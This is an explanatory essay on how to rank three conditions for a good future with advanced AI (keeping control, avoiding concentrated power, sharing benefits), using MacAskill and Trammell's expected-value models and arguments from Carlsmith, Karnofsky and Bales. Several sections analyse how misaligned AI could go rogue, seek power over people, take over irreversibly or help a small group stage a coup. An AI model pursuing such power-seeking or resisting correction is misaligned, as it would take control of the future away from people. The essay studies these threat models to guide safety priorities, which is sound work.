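# Avoiding loss of control, avoiding concentrated power and realising benefits: the order of conditions for a good future with advanced AI

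## The three conditions and what it means to put them in order

People who write about advanced AI broadly agree that three conditions must hold for it to leave the world better off: humans keep control of the systems they build, no small group uses those systems to seize power over everyone else, and the benefits arrive and reach more than a few people. They disagree about whether one of these conditions comes before the others, and about what "before" means here.

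One of the plainest answers comes from *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay by Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The essay sketches a path with two numbered steps. The first is to solve the alignment problem, by which Altman means robustly guaranteeing that AI systems learn and act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term". The second, which opens with the word "then", is to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated with any person, company or country. Control therefore gets its own step, while the spread of power and the spread of benefits share the second. Altman says only that this "might be" the best path, and two items in a long, cheerful essay shouldn't be read as settled doctrine. They are still a useful example because "then" could mean several quite different things.

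### The terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The comparison goes back to a 2016 definition by the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) lists it alongside three later definitions. The paper's argument for such a high bar is that electricity changed daily life and nuclear weapons changed war, but neither altered the nature of civilisation as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did. The definition doesn't require a machine that thinks like a person. The robots in Altman's essay would probably qualify, because they dig and refine minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that build more robots.

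Superintelligence, unlike transformative AI, is defined by ability rather than effects. It means AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The definition is limited to "nearly all" because some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, leave no room to be much better than a competent adult. A system that did a decade's worth of research in a month, across most fields, would be a fair example.

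Alignment is the ambiguous term. In its narrow sense, it means making AI reliably pursue what its operators or designers intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of failure. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. But in the report's glossary, the intentions may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, and whether a system counts as aligned can depend on which group is chosen. Altman's example of misaligned AI is the social media feed, which keeps people scrolling against their long-term preferences. If the company wanted people to scroll, the feed does what the company intended, and it is misaligned only when judged by what users or society as a whole intend.

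The definition of alignment affects the question of order. If alignment means that AI serves what everybody wants in the long run, then an AI that helped a small group take over a country would not be aligned. Solving alignment would already rule out much of what Altman's second step is meant to prevent, and "alignment first" would be nearly true by definition. In the narrow sense, an AI that perfectly obeys a tyrant who owns it is still aligned. We need the narrow sense to discuss the order of the conditions because it keeps them separate.

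Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that shape their future. Official definitions are similar. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Definitions differ on how people lose control. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith counts only cases in which AI "goes rogue", seeking power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, and excludes power that people hand over willingly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) allows for a loss of control that begins with people deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems. Bengio and colleagues also recognise a passive form, in which people rely on AI for so many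 decisions that they gradually lose control. AI takeover is the narrower case in which misaligned AI seizes power for itself.

The AI general in Carlsmith's essay can illustrate both dangers. A dictator puts the AI in charge of the army. It has gone rogue if it ignores orders or refuses to give the army back, but not if it invades a neighbour because the dictator wanted the territory. If the president of a republic orders the same general to shut down parliament and it obeys, the AI is still working as its operator intends, but the result is illegitimate power concentration, in which a small group gains largely unchecked power by means outside accepted legal and political processes.

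The benefits are the good that AI could do if people directed it well, such as curing a cancer. The third condition is that people realise these benefits and share them, which working technology alone does not ensure. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, compare AI with electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s, and concede that many of electricity's benefits reached people unevenly.

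### Control and benefits as a single goal

Altman's list gives control and benefits separate steps. Carlsmith makes them one goal in the opening essay of a series on solving the alignment problem for superintelligence. To have solved alignment by his definition, people must have avoided a loss of control (safety), gained access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI (benefits), built superintelligent agents, and become able to draw out those agents' main useful abilities safely.

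The last two parts are included because people can keep control without satisfying both. People *avoid* the problem if they never build superintelligent agents. They *handle* it if they build such agents and keep control, but can use them safely only for limited work, such as mathematical research. In either case, they might still gain the main benefits another way, perhaps through narrower AI systems or enhanced human thinking. If they don't, Carlsmith calls the result a "costly non-failure", because he uses "failure" only for loss of control.

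Carlsmith joins the two goals because pursuing the benefits creates the danger. People can avoid the danger of superintelligence by not building it. An instruction to secure control first is therefore incomplete without an account of how much benefit people should give up to do so, and for how long. Carlsmith would accept a "costly non-failure", in which people avoid losing control but give up some of the benefits, if he had to, so he still ranks avoiding loss of control above gaining the benefits.

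Carlsmith's definition requires only *access* to the benefits of superintelligence. This condition still holds if people could have used superintelligence to cure cancer and chose not to, or if a totalitarian regime has it and uses it mostly for bad ends. Someone could therefore solve alignment in Carlsmith's sense while the world failed both to avoid concentrated power and to realise the benefits. Carlsmith says that a solution in his sense is far from enough for a good future.

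The definition also makes the conditions harder to put in order. Carlsmith cares most about what he calls transition benefits, meaning help from well-directed AI in making the next generation of systems safe, governing AI and deciding what to do next. These benefits come before control of later systems and make that control easier to achieve. Altman and Pachocki similarly think researchers at OpenAI will need AI systems working alongside them to make sufficient progress on alignment. If they are right, no one can finish the first step of the 2025 list without some of the benefits of the second.

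Control, power and benefits are the conditions that writers try to rank against each other, though some authors would add to the list. Avoiding a war between great powers is an obvious candidate. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, a statement of OpenAI's aims, wants society-wide defences against new pathogens that AI might help someone create. *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, also covers rights for AI systems and the governance of space. All of these may matter a great deal, but a war or a pandemic would threaten a good future whichever of the three conditions people tackled first.

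Digital minds are harder to set aside. Carlsmith thinks AI systems may well be moral patients, beings whose interests count for their own sake. If they are, he writes, nearly every technique for controlling them raises disturbing ethical questions, and some kinds of control could be unjust. This worry affects which kinds of control are acceptable and who should share in the benefits, so it doesn't need to be a fourth condition in the order.

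### Four meanings of "first"

Suppose a charity wants to fly vaccines to a remote town. The plane has to land safely, a local militia must not steal the cargo, and nurses have to give the injections. Someone at the planning meeting says the plane comes first. This could mean at least four things.

It could mean that the landing happens earlier in time, which is true, but the charity may still need to start work on the later steps before the plane lands. If the nurses need a month's training, that has to start well before anyone fuels the plane.

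The order could mean that the other steps logically require the landing. The injections do, since vaccine in a crashed plane helps no one. But some of the benefit could survive a theft, because a militia that stole the cargo might vaccinate its own families or sell doses to the town. Each pair of conditions therefore has to be checked separately, since one condition may depend on the other in some pairs but not in others.

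Or the speaker could mean that a crash would be the worst thing that could go wrong. It would kill the crew and destroy the vaccine, while a missing nurse might cause a week's delay.

Finally, the claim could be about effort, meaning that the charity should spend its next hour on the plane. Here the speaker may be wrong. The engineers have checked the engines twice, but nobody has telephoned the clinic to ask whether the nurses are at work. The charity should spend the next hour making that call, even though the plane comes earliest, the injections cannot happen without it and its failure would be the worst.

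People conflate these four claims in arguments about AI, but each needs different evidence. A claim about time needs evidence about the order of events and how long the preparations take. A single counterexample, such as a dictatorship that does cure cancer, would refute a claim about dependence. A claim about severity depends on how bad the outcomes would be and whether anyone could undo them. A claim about effort depends on what people are already doing and how much difference one more person would make.

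*All Watched Over* (2026), a blog post that followed a conversation with Altman about AI, objects directly to the claim about time, arguing that developers have to build the distribution of AI's power into the technology from the start. The post compares the alternative to violent revolutions, which often produce dictatorships, and doubts that "centralized means" can lead to a decentralized future. The plan could fail if whoever holds the power after the first step uses it to prevent the second. An early arrangement can also persist without anyone defending it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the mild example of the QWERTY keyboard, which typists adopted in the 1870s and which became so widespread that switching grew extremely hard. Writers on AI call it lock-in when an arrangement of power or values becomes practically irreversible. If lock-in can happen during the first step, then preventing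 concentrated power belongs in that step too, even though the benefits can only be spread widely afterwards.

Separating the four meanings also helps explain what OpenAI's leaders have written since 2025, which looks inconsistent if it is all read as a timetable. In April 2026 Altman put resistance to concentrated power first in a numbered list of principles and mentioned technical alignment under the fourth. In June Altman and Pachocki set the company three goals to pursue at once: an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth with widely shared gains, and a personal AGI for everyone on Earth. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that equals or surpasses people at almost all cognitive tasks.) In September Altman named loss of control and concentrated power side by side (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*).

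Then, on 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its own future. This is a strong ranking by severity, since it puts control above all the benefits. The statement also makes a claim about dependence. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the two executives want AI companies to pass each threshold of capability only after they have shown that their safeguards are adequate. The two steps of 2025 are now repeated at each level, with some control required before some capability. This is more plausible than a single moment at which alignment is solved and distribution begins. But Constantin points out that the proposal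 leaves open where the first limit should be and who would check that companies respect it.

None of those statements settles where effort should go now. That depends on which condition is *binding*, meaning the one where a small improvement would add most to the expected value of the future. In the charity example, the plane might have a 95 per cent chance of landing, the cargo a 90 per cent chance of escaping the militia, and the clinic a 50 per cent chance of having nurses. If the chances are independent and success needs all three, raising the chance of having nurses by one percentage point raises the chance of success by almost 0.9 of a point, while the same increase for the plane adds less than half a point. The nurses are therefore the binding condition, even though a crash would be worse than an empty clinic.

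Working on a binding condition can still be the wrong use of the next hour. If the nurses are on strike and no telephone call will bring them back, it may be better to spend the hour checking the tyres. Whether a condition is binding depends on how much an improvement would be worth, but choosing what to work on also depends on how hard that improvement would be to achieve.

The philosopher William MacAskill makes this kind of judgement about the future as a whole. He distinguishes Surviving, the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, from Flourishing, the expected value of the future if people avoid that loss. Forethought's *Better Futures* treats the value of the future as roughly the product of the two. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) thinks that Flourishing has more at stake and fewer people working on it, but is probably harder to improve. He concludes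 that work on the two is "in the same ballpark of priority".

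## How to work out which condition limits the outcome most

MacAskill's view that Surviving and Flourishing deserve similar priority starts from a short calculation in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), which he wrote with the economist Philip Trammell.

They measure value as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe. Extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 1. "Best feasible" means a future at the 99.99th percentile of those you think could happen, so it's extremely good without strictly being a maximum. The expected value of the future is then

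(chance of surviving × value if people survive) + (chance of not surviving × value if they don't).

Not surviving means a near-total loss of value, so everything after the plus sign disappears.

They also have to deal with later centuries. A civilisation that gets through this century and dies out in the year 3000 has realised almost none of what a billion years could hold, so nearly all the expected value lies in futures that survive the later centuries too. MacAskill and Trammell assume that nobody alive today can change the odds of that later survival. Those odds then multiply the value of every option by the same number. This can't affect which option is best, so they leave it out and arrive at

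V ≈ S × F,

where S is Surviving and F is Flourishing.

Suppose S is 80 per cent and F is 10 per cent, which is close to MacAskill's view. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, or 8 per cent of the best feasible one. Raising S by one percentage point gives 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.081, a gain of 0.001. Raising F by one point gives 0.8 × 0.11 = 0.088, a gain of 0.008, which is eight times as large because S is eight times F. An extra point of survival adds less because the future it makes more likely is only 10 per cent as good as it could be, whereas an extra point of flourishing counts in the 80 per cent of cases where we survive. When factors multiply like this, the smallest one limits the outcome most, because raising it by one point produces the largest gain.

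Percentage points aren't an entirely fair unit, since S has only 20 left to gain and F has 90. MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare the effects of removing 1 per cent of each shortfall. Doing so raises S to 80.2 per cent and adds 0.0002 to the value of the future. It raises F to 10.9 per cent and adds 0.0072, which is 36 times as much. The same ratio holds for complete solutions. MacAskill estimates that eliminating every risk to survival would add 2 per cent of the best feasible value, while making every surviving future ideal would add 72 per cent. Raising F from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as eliminating every risk to survival.

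Other estimates of S and F give very different multiples:

| S | F | One-point gain in F, relative to S | 1% cut in F's shortfall, relative to S's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 times | 1.9 times |
| 80% | 10% | 8 times | 36 times |
| 95% | 5% | 19 times | 361 times |
| 99% | 1% | 99 times | 9,801 times |

MacAskill and Trammell consider the whole range from the top row to the bottom row reasonable, but lean towards the bottom. Allowing for their uncertainty, they estimate that the problem of poor futures is about 100 times as large as the problem of not surviving.

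The figures in the last column vary widely because each is the odds of surviving multiplied by the odds against flourishing. (At 80 and 10 per cent, these are 4 to 1 and 9 to 1, which gives 36.) Nobody has measured either probability, and moving both guesses slightly towards the extremes makes the figure much larger. It is much easier to tell which condition is binding than by how much, because F is binding on both measures whenever it's smaller than S. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) argues that F is low, but concedes that improving survival would gain more if survivors were very likely to reach a near-best future.

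### Three conditions instead of two

The two-factor model is little help in ranking control against the spread of power, because a failure of either can count as survival or non-survival. MacAskill and Trammell treat a future as non-survival if its value is near zero, meaning within 0.1 percentage points of it. If an AI takes over and fills the galaxy with paperclips, that counts as non-survival. But if the AI's projects turn out to be worth 3 per cent of the best feasible future, that counts as survival with low flourishing, even though no human has any say. Dictatorships can also fall into either category. MacAskill and Trammell admit that this can be unintuitive. They considered dividing futures by whether humans are in control, but found that line very blurry, and they didn't think a future without human control would always be close to zero in value.

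Other definitions of existential catastrophe would include different outcomes. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to define it as a loss of expected value or a loss of potential. Under a dictatorship that might one day reform, the future has lost much of its expected value but perhaps not its potential.

Giving each condition its own term avoids the problem. The formula below is this reference's own illustration, with invented inputs:

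V = A[BF + (1 − B)c] + (1 − A)m

Here A is the chance that people keep control of AI, and B is the chance that they avoid concentrated power, given that they keep control. F is the value of the future if they manage both, and it stands for how fully people realise and share the benefits. It's narrower than MacAskill's F because it leaves out futures under concentrated power. The value of those futures is c, and the value after an AI takeover is m.

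If A = 0.8, B = 0.75 and F = 0.2, and we set c and m to zero for now, the future is worth 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.12. Raising A by 0.01 adds 0.0015 to that value, raising B by 0.01 adds 0.0016, and raising F by 0.01 adds 0.006. F limits the outcome most, since raising it adds almost four times as much as raising B. Raising B adds slightly more than raising A because B is slightly less likely to hold.

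If a future under concentrated power is instead worth 0.1, half as much as the good outcome, keeping control becomes more valuable, because it leads to a future of some value even if a small group then seizes power. A point on A now adds 0.00175. Avoiding concentration becomes less valuable, because less is lost if it fails, and a point on B adds only 0.0008, so A now ranks above B. The table shows these two cases and two more.

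| Assumptions | One point on A | One point on B | One point on F |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0, m = 0 | 0.0015 | 0.0016 | 0.006 |
| c = 0.1, m = 0 | 0.00175 | 0.0008 | 0.006 |
| c = 0.1, m = 0.1 | 0.00075 | 0.0008 | 0.006 |
| A = 0.1, c = 0, m = 0 | 0.0015 | 0.0002 | 0.00075 |

Small changes in c or m can reverse the order of A and B. With m at zero, A overtakes B once c passes about 0.0095, so rule by a few people would need to be worth only about 1 per cent of the best feasible future. Raising m to match c puts B back in front, as in the third row. Whenever c and m are equal, the less likely condition comes first, however bad the failures are. Anyone who thinks control is more pressing must therefore believe either that people are less likely to keep control than to avoid concentrated power afterwards, or that rule by a few people would be better than rule by AI, which needs a separate argument.

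The values can also be negative. *Better Futures* includes a model in which the value of the future is a product of factors between 0 and 1. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, a blog post on the series, calls this a major mistake, because a future could easily be worse than nothing if people spread suffering wildlife through space or ignored the interests of digital minds. In the three-condition formula, if c is −0.1 and m is zero, a point on B is worth 0.0024 and a point on A is worth 0.00125. If c fell below −0.6, the average future under human control would be worse than nothing, and raising A would do harm. MacAskill and Trammell rule this out by assuming F is positive on average.

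Even setting the value of an AI takeover at zero is partly a choice. If alien civilisations would otherwise settle this part of the universe and use it well, an AI that spread worthless structures through it would make the universe worse. MacAskill and Trammell avoid this problem by defining the zero point as the world after such a takeover. They also think it more likely than not that, if humans alone died out, another species on Earth would eventually build a civilisation. That could still happen after a pandemic that killed every human, but presumably not after a takeover by an expansionist AI. The argument therefore weakens the case for preventing pandemics more than the case for keeping control of AI.

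### Which worlds a rescue saves

So far we have varied each condition separately. But a world that nearly lost control of its AI is probably not an average world, and this changes the value of saving it.

In *Which World Gets Saved*, Trammell (2018) imagines two possibilities for human nature: either violence keeps declining until it disappears, or people keep starting world wars forever. An asteroid threatens both worlds equally, so deflecting it saves a world with average prospects. Preventing a nuclear war is more likely to save a violent world, which may have a worse future. Preventing one catastrophe could therefore be worth much more than preventing another that is equally likely and equally deadly.

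MacAskill and Trammell later gave a numerical example of this idea. Suppose 100 worlds are well run, with F at 19 per cent, and 100 are badly run, with F at 1 per cent, so the average F is 10 per cent. Catastrophe threatens 2 of the well-run worlds and 38 of the badly run ones, an overall risk of 20 per cent. Someone who learns that they have just averted a catastrophe is in one of those 40 worlds, and there is a 95 per cent chance that it is badly run. The expected F there is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9 per cent, so averting the catastrophe is worth about a fifth of what it would be worth at the average F.

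The drop is a little steeper than that. F is supposed to be the value of the future *given* survival, and 98 of the 160 worlds that survive unaided are well run, so the starting figure is 12 per cent rather than 10.

How much of this discount applies to AI depends on why control was at risk. If the risk came from companies racing each other and ignoring warnings, those companies would still exist after takeover was averted. The near miss is much weaker evidence of bad management if careful people nearly failed to solve a hard technical problem. Commenters on Trammell's post similarly objected that many catastrophes would be accidents and that people's behaviour depends heavily on their circumstances, so one near miss may be weak evidence of how the next thousand years will go.

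There is also an argument for expecting rescued worlds to be better than average. Nobody knows how much ability a perfectly designed AI could get from a given amount of computation. If it could get a great deal, AI may improve too fast for people to keep control, but the same efficiency would let survivors produce more value from each computer they own. MacAskill and Trammell find the argument for a discount stronger but call the matter debatable.

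In the three-condition formula, the discount can lower the value of raising A through both B and F, since a badly run world is more likely to suffer a power grab and less likely to use its AI well. Suppose that in worlds rescued from takeover, B is only 0.5 and F is only 0.1. With c and m at zero, raising A by one percentage point then adds 0.0005 instead of 0.0015. The discount doesn't seem to apply to work on F. MacAskill and Trammell see no strong reason to think that worlds where someone raises F are especially unlikely to survive.

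The expected value of the future also depends on whether the conditions tend to rise and fall together. *Better Futures* considers a future whose value is the product of five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the factors are independent, the expected value is 1/32. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 1/6, more than five times as much, even though each factor's average is the same. MacAskill concludes that one ruler who gets either every major decision right or every one wrong could be better in expectation than many decision-makers who reliably get some right and some wrong. This goes against his general case for spreading power out, and given the record of centralised power, he wants the argument investigated thoroughly before anyone acts on it.

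A single action can also push two conditions in opposite directions. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives a formula for this. If P is the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K is the value of the future when people avoid it, an action that changes them from P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁ adds

(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

The essay's example is a strong world government that cuts the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1 per cent to zero, but makes civilisation more authoritarian and 5 per cent less valuable for ever. The value of the future falls from 0.99K₀ to 0.95K₀, so the government does more harm than good, although it would look like a success if we counted only its effect on survival.

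### How far effort moves each condition

A condition can be binding and still be a poor thing to work on, as the nurses' strike was in the vaccine example. MacAskill and Trammell use a standard framework that compares problems by scale (how much value is at stake), neglectedness (how few resources the problem already gets) and tractability (how much of it extra resources would solve). They put the scale of poor futures at about 100 times that of not surviving. They guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than Surviving and 10 to 100 times less tractable, and say these differences roughly cancel.

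If they cancel, the hundredfold advantage in scale remains. But MacAskill and Trammell's "same ballpark" verdict is far weaker. Some of their caution comes from doubts about tractability, which they call the least certain of the three estimates and the most likely place for the case to fail. There are also other reasons to doubt the hundredfold figure.

People work on one part of the shortfall in flourishing, such as AI rights or the governance of space, and nobody works on the whole. Suppose an F of 10 per cent is the product of three equal factors, each about 46 per cent. Cutting the shortfall in one factor by 1 per cent raises the value of the future by about 1.2 per cent. If S is 80 per cent, the same cut in its shortfall raises that value by 0.25 per cent. Work on one factor of F therefore has an advantage of less than five to one over work on S, compared with 36 to one for F as a whole.

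If the value of the future is the product of many factors, adding factors lowers flourishing (F) without making any one of them more rewarding to fix. Suppose a hundred factors each stand at one half. Perfecting one of them doubles the value of the future, while abolishing a 20 per cent risk to survival raises it by a quarter. The first gain is four times as large, which isn't enough to outweigh extreme intractability. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* argues that with hundreds of factors, the expected future might be worth only a minute fraction of a near-best one, and that work on flourishing would then matter more than work on survival even if it were extremely intractable. An advantage that large requires a project that can improve many factors at once. MacAskill's candidate is getting wiser and more responsible people into the key positions during an intelligence explosion.

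Comparing equal *efforts*, rather than equal improvements as above, gives another reason to favour the less likely condition. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), by Fin Moorhouse and Carlo Leonardo Attubato, assumes that a unit of effort multiplies the odds of success by the same amount wherever they start. Effort that lifts a chance from 50 to 60 per cent would lift one of 98 per cent only to about 98.7. A small unit of effort therefore changes a probability p by αp(1 − p), where α measures how much control people have. With S at 80 per cent, F at 10 per cent and the same α for both, effort on F is worth (1 − F)/(1 − S) = 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times as much as effort on S.

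Moorhouse and Attubato then allow for not knowing how hard the problem is. They imagine someone lobbying a city council for a bill that has even odds of passing. If the councillors are undecided, lobbying could easily tip the vote. If they will follow the mayor, who has already decided one way or the other, the odds may still look even to an outsider, but lobbying will do much less. Suppose the real chance of passing is either 5 or 95 per cent. Lobbying then moves the outcome about a fifth as far as it would if the chance really were 50 per cent. In general, the expected effect of a unit of effort is

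α[p̄(1 − p̄) − Var(p)],

where p̄ is the average estimate of the chance and Var(p), its variance, measures how widely the possible true values spread around that average.

Flourishing may be nearly certain or nearly impossible whatever anyone does. On the essay's best-guess numbers, this uncertainty cuts the expected effect of work on flourishing by about 60 per cent. It affects work on survival less, partly because near misses with nuclear weapons give people some evidence about how safe they are. Work on survival then looks about twice as good relative to work on flourishing as it did before, which would reduce the ratio in favour of flourishing from 4.5 to a little over 2. Moorhouse and Attubato are wary of drawing big conclusions from this, and they treat F as the chance of a mostly great future rather than as an average value. Still, a ratio of two to one fits the phrase "same ballpark"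 far better than a hundred to one.

This assumes that people have equal control over S and F, which is the most doubtful step. MacAskill and Trammell give several reasons for thinking they have less control over F. The American government values a statistical life (the amount people will pay to reduce their risk of death, scaled up to one whole death) at around $10 million. At that price, Americans should together be willing to pay more than $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1-percentage-point risk of a catastrophe that killed them all. They spend far less, but campaigners can try to increase support for spending by showing people the danger. Hardly anyone has a similar wish to see distant galaxies put to good use. This makes Flourishing more neglected but also harder to win support for. A company can pay for alignment research on its own, whereas AI rights or rules for space would probably need laws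 and perhaps treaties. Some of these questions will also arise late in an intelligence explosion, when early work may be irrelevant.

On the other side, they point to the record of AI safety. A decade before they wrote, two small institutes were almost the only places to work on AI takeover, and they themselves were very sceptical that anyone could make progress. By 2025 there were dozens of organisations. They expect that research and new organisations could bring similar progress on flourishing, and suggest starting with small present-day versions of the big questions, such as who may mine asteroids or which values to give current AI models. They admit that this could take years, and that the case for the most neglected of this work is stronger if AGI is at least three years away.

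Avoiding concentrated power belongs partly to Flourishing, but it doesn't fit neatly on either side of their comparison because people already fear dictatorship and want to prevent it. MacAskill and Trammell add that although many people work against autocracy, very few work on preventing military coups that rely on AI. If that's still true, B may be the easiest of the three conditions to improve with a little more effort, even when F limits the outcome most.

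### If takeover is likely

The calculations above use a fairly high chance of keeping control. Many people who work on alignment think it's much lower, and the last row of the three-condition table is closer to their view. With A at 0.1, a point on A is worth twice as much as a point on F and more than seven times as much as a point on B. The point on A is still worth 0.0015, as in the first row, because lowering A only reduces the value of points on F and B, which depend on keeping control.

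In the two-factor model, survival comes first when S is below F. With MacAskill's F of 10 per cent, this requires a risk of near-total loss above 90 per cent. A lower risk is enough if F is higher. Someone who puts S at 30 per cent, and thinks that people who kept control would build a world 80 per cent as good as the best feasible one, should work on survival first.

*Focusing on Flourishing Even When Survival is Unlikely*, a blog post on this case, grants that even at a 99 per cent chance of extinction, a project that made surviving futures 100 times better would be worth as much as removing the whole risk. The post still advises against looking for such a project, because the worlds that survive against such odds would be strange. Perhaps terrorists destroyed the data centres, or civilisation collapsed and people lost most of their knowledge. Plans based on present trends may not work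 in these worlds, and whatever event saved people may also undo policies meant to improve the future.

The strange worlds also differ from one another. People might survive because governments turned out far saner than expected, or because governments turned out far less sane and blundered into a nuclear war that stopped AI development. Moving power from AI companies to governments beforehand would improve the future in the first world and worsen it in the second, and nobody could know in advance which one they would get. The post allows that survival could instead depend on pure luck within one training run, with the rest of the world ordinary, but its author thinks stranger explanations are more likely.

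The post's list of ways people might survive also includes an AI-enabled coup. In that world, people would have kept control of AI only because a few of them had seized power over everyone else. For a pessimist who thinks this is one of the likelier ways to escape an AI takeover, B is low given A, and much of the probability gained by raising A goes to a future worth c.

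## The argument for securing control of AI first

People who expect humanity to lose control of AI don't need a formula to tell them what to work on. If AI takes over, they argue, it will no longer matter who would have ruled or how widely the benefits would have spread. The argument has five steps:

1. Developers may build a misaligned superintelligence, and it could take over the world.
2. People could not reverse the takeover.
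3. From then on AI would settle every later question, including who holds power and who benefits.
4. So success with the other conditions is worth nothing unless people keep control.
5. So people should secure control before they turn to anything else.

This is the preemption argument. Its first three steps are predictions, the fourth is about value and the fifth is advice. Someone could accept the first four and still reject the fifth.

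Holden Karnofsky gives a short version of this argument in his 2023 overview, *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*. He lists six issues that could change the long-run future: misaligned AI, large imbalances of power between countries or coalitions, what people use early AI systems for, how the law treats new forms of life such as digital people, which policies and norms survive the transition, and how fast everything happens. He writes that the other five "seem irrelevant" if misaligned AI defeats humanity. He thinks that without AI, the long-run future would depend mainly on how people treated one another, but that this would have little influence after a takeover.

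Karnofsky does put misaligned AI first, but mostly for other reasons. He thinks it's very hard to know today which laws for digital people, or which early uses of AI, will still look right in a radically different world. He is confident of only two broad aims, that AI shouldn't defeat humanity and that good decision-makers should make the key decisions. The second is hard to act on, because when a company races to build AI before a rival it considers irresponsible, the rival often says the same about that company. He also thinks that misalignment is likely by default, that wider understanding of the danger would help people avoid it, and that people underrate it compared with the worry about who builds powerful AI first. These reasons depend on how tractable and neglected the problem is, so they could stop being true even if a takeover would still be permanent. Karnofsky calls his priorities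 "far from absolute".

Karnofsky's ranking also fits his fairly hopeful view of what happens if people keep control. He guesses that life will probably be better in the long run than it is today, partly because a rich enough society could meet everyone's needs cheaply. MacAskill could agree and still think flourishing is the bigger problem, because he compares the future with the best feasible one, while Karnofsky compares it with today.

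### How AI power could leave people powerless

The preemption argument assumes that people lose power when AI gains it. The philosopher Adam Bales shows in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that this doesn't automatically follow, because "power" can mean power *over* people or power *to* do things. Power over people is the ability to make them do what they otherwise wouldn't, and anyone subjected to illegitimate power of this kind has by definition lost something. But one person can gain power to do things without others losing out. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and influence, and the patients gain too.

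The standard argument for expecting AI to seek power is about power to do things. Money, computers and technology help with almost any goal, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to acquire them. The argument needs another step to get from acquiring these resources to a takeover, and Bales considers two possibilities.

One argument is that AI would seek power over people, either to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. This argument holds only if AI is strong enough to dominate people but still weak enough to need their work or be threatened by their resistance, a range that Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. Force would also have to serve the AI better than trade. People might fight back with the help of AI systems they still controlled, and an AI that could buy what it wanted might prefer to avoid that risk.

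The other possibility is that AI could take resources people need, even if we were no use and no threat to it. Whether it would do so depends on its goals. A system whose goal is to give sound advice on one share purchase within the next minute has no use for the whole economy, but one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, might. Bales calls the second kind of goal broadly scoped, and nearly all of the most extreme outcomes in his paper depend on goals of this kind.

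He also distinguishes three things that could happen to people. Domination means AI has illegitimate power over them. Incapacitation means they can no longer build decent lives, for example because they can't get food, shelter or company. Disenfranchisement means humanity has lost its influence over the direction of civilisation, so neither a human dictator nor voters could govern.

The third can happen without the second. Bales imagines AI systems that settle the rest of the galaxy and leave people most of Earth's resources, perhaps out of slight concern for them or because people have weapons that deter an attack. Humanity would have no say in nearly everything that happened afterwards, but the people on Earth would still care a great deal whether a tyrant ruled them and who could get medicine. Step 3 would therefore fail on Earth, though it would hold for the rest of the galaxy. The other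 conditions would still matter, but for a much smaller share of the future.

Bales thinks the case that AI would disempower humans is relatively strong if AI systems are radically more capable than people and pursue broadly scoped goals without limit. But he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative, and he is sceptical that takeover will happen.

Step 2 is easier to defend, at least for an AI that wants to keep its position. Karnofsky describes a defeated humanity as either dead or contained, and in neither case could people interfere with what AI did next. Software also has no natural lifespan, whereas human regimes often fall when a ruler dies. But Bales suggests that an AI might disempower people while it needed their work and leave them alone once it no longer did, particularly if its goals were narrow.

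A dictatorship might also be permanent. Karnofsky points out that whoever set up a community of digital people could write software to reset it if somebody else came to power. A regime like that would also settle every later question. Steps 2 to 4 would then support stopping dictators first as strongly as they support controlling AI first, so choosing between the two would require another reason.

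### Why even a tyrant needs alignment

The tie-breaker is the dependence argument, which holds that a human ruler who relies on AI has to be able to control it. A general who takes a country with an army of robots keeps it only while the robots follow orders. A misaligned AI that can overthrow a parliament can also overthrow a junta. Lasting human power of any kind, good or bad, therefore requires some alignment, but humans can keep control of AI even if nobody has prevented a coup. The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes a similar point in the subtitle of an essay on his website, Keep the Future Human, which warns that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it".

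The argument is sound, but it covers only lasting concentrations of power. A coup might take a few days, and the plotters need AI that obeys them only for that long and on those tasks. It doesn't have to be superintelligent or behave well towards anyone else, so partial alignment could be enough. A small group might seize a country with AI that mostly does as it's told, then lose control of a more capable AI system ten years later. Anyone who had waited for alignment to be solved before addressing the risk of a power grab would have been too late.

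Even if we accept steps 1 to 4, step 5 doesn't follow. Good government is worth nothing after a takeover, but control of AI is also worth nothing if people use it to build a world with no value. Control isn't more important just because it comes first, so the case for putting effort into it still depends on how likely control is to fail and how much additional work would reduce that risk.

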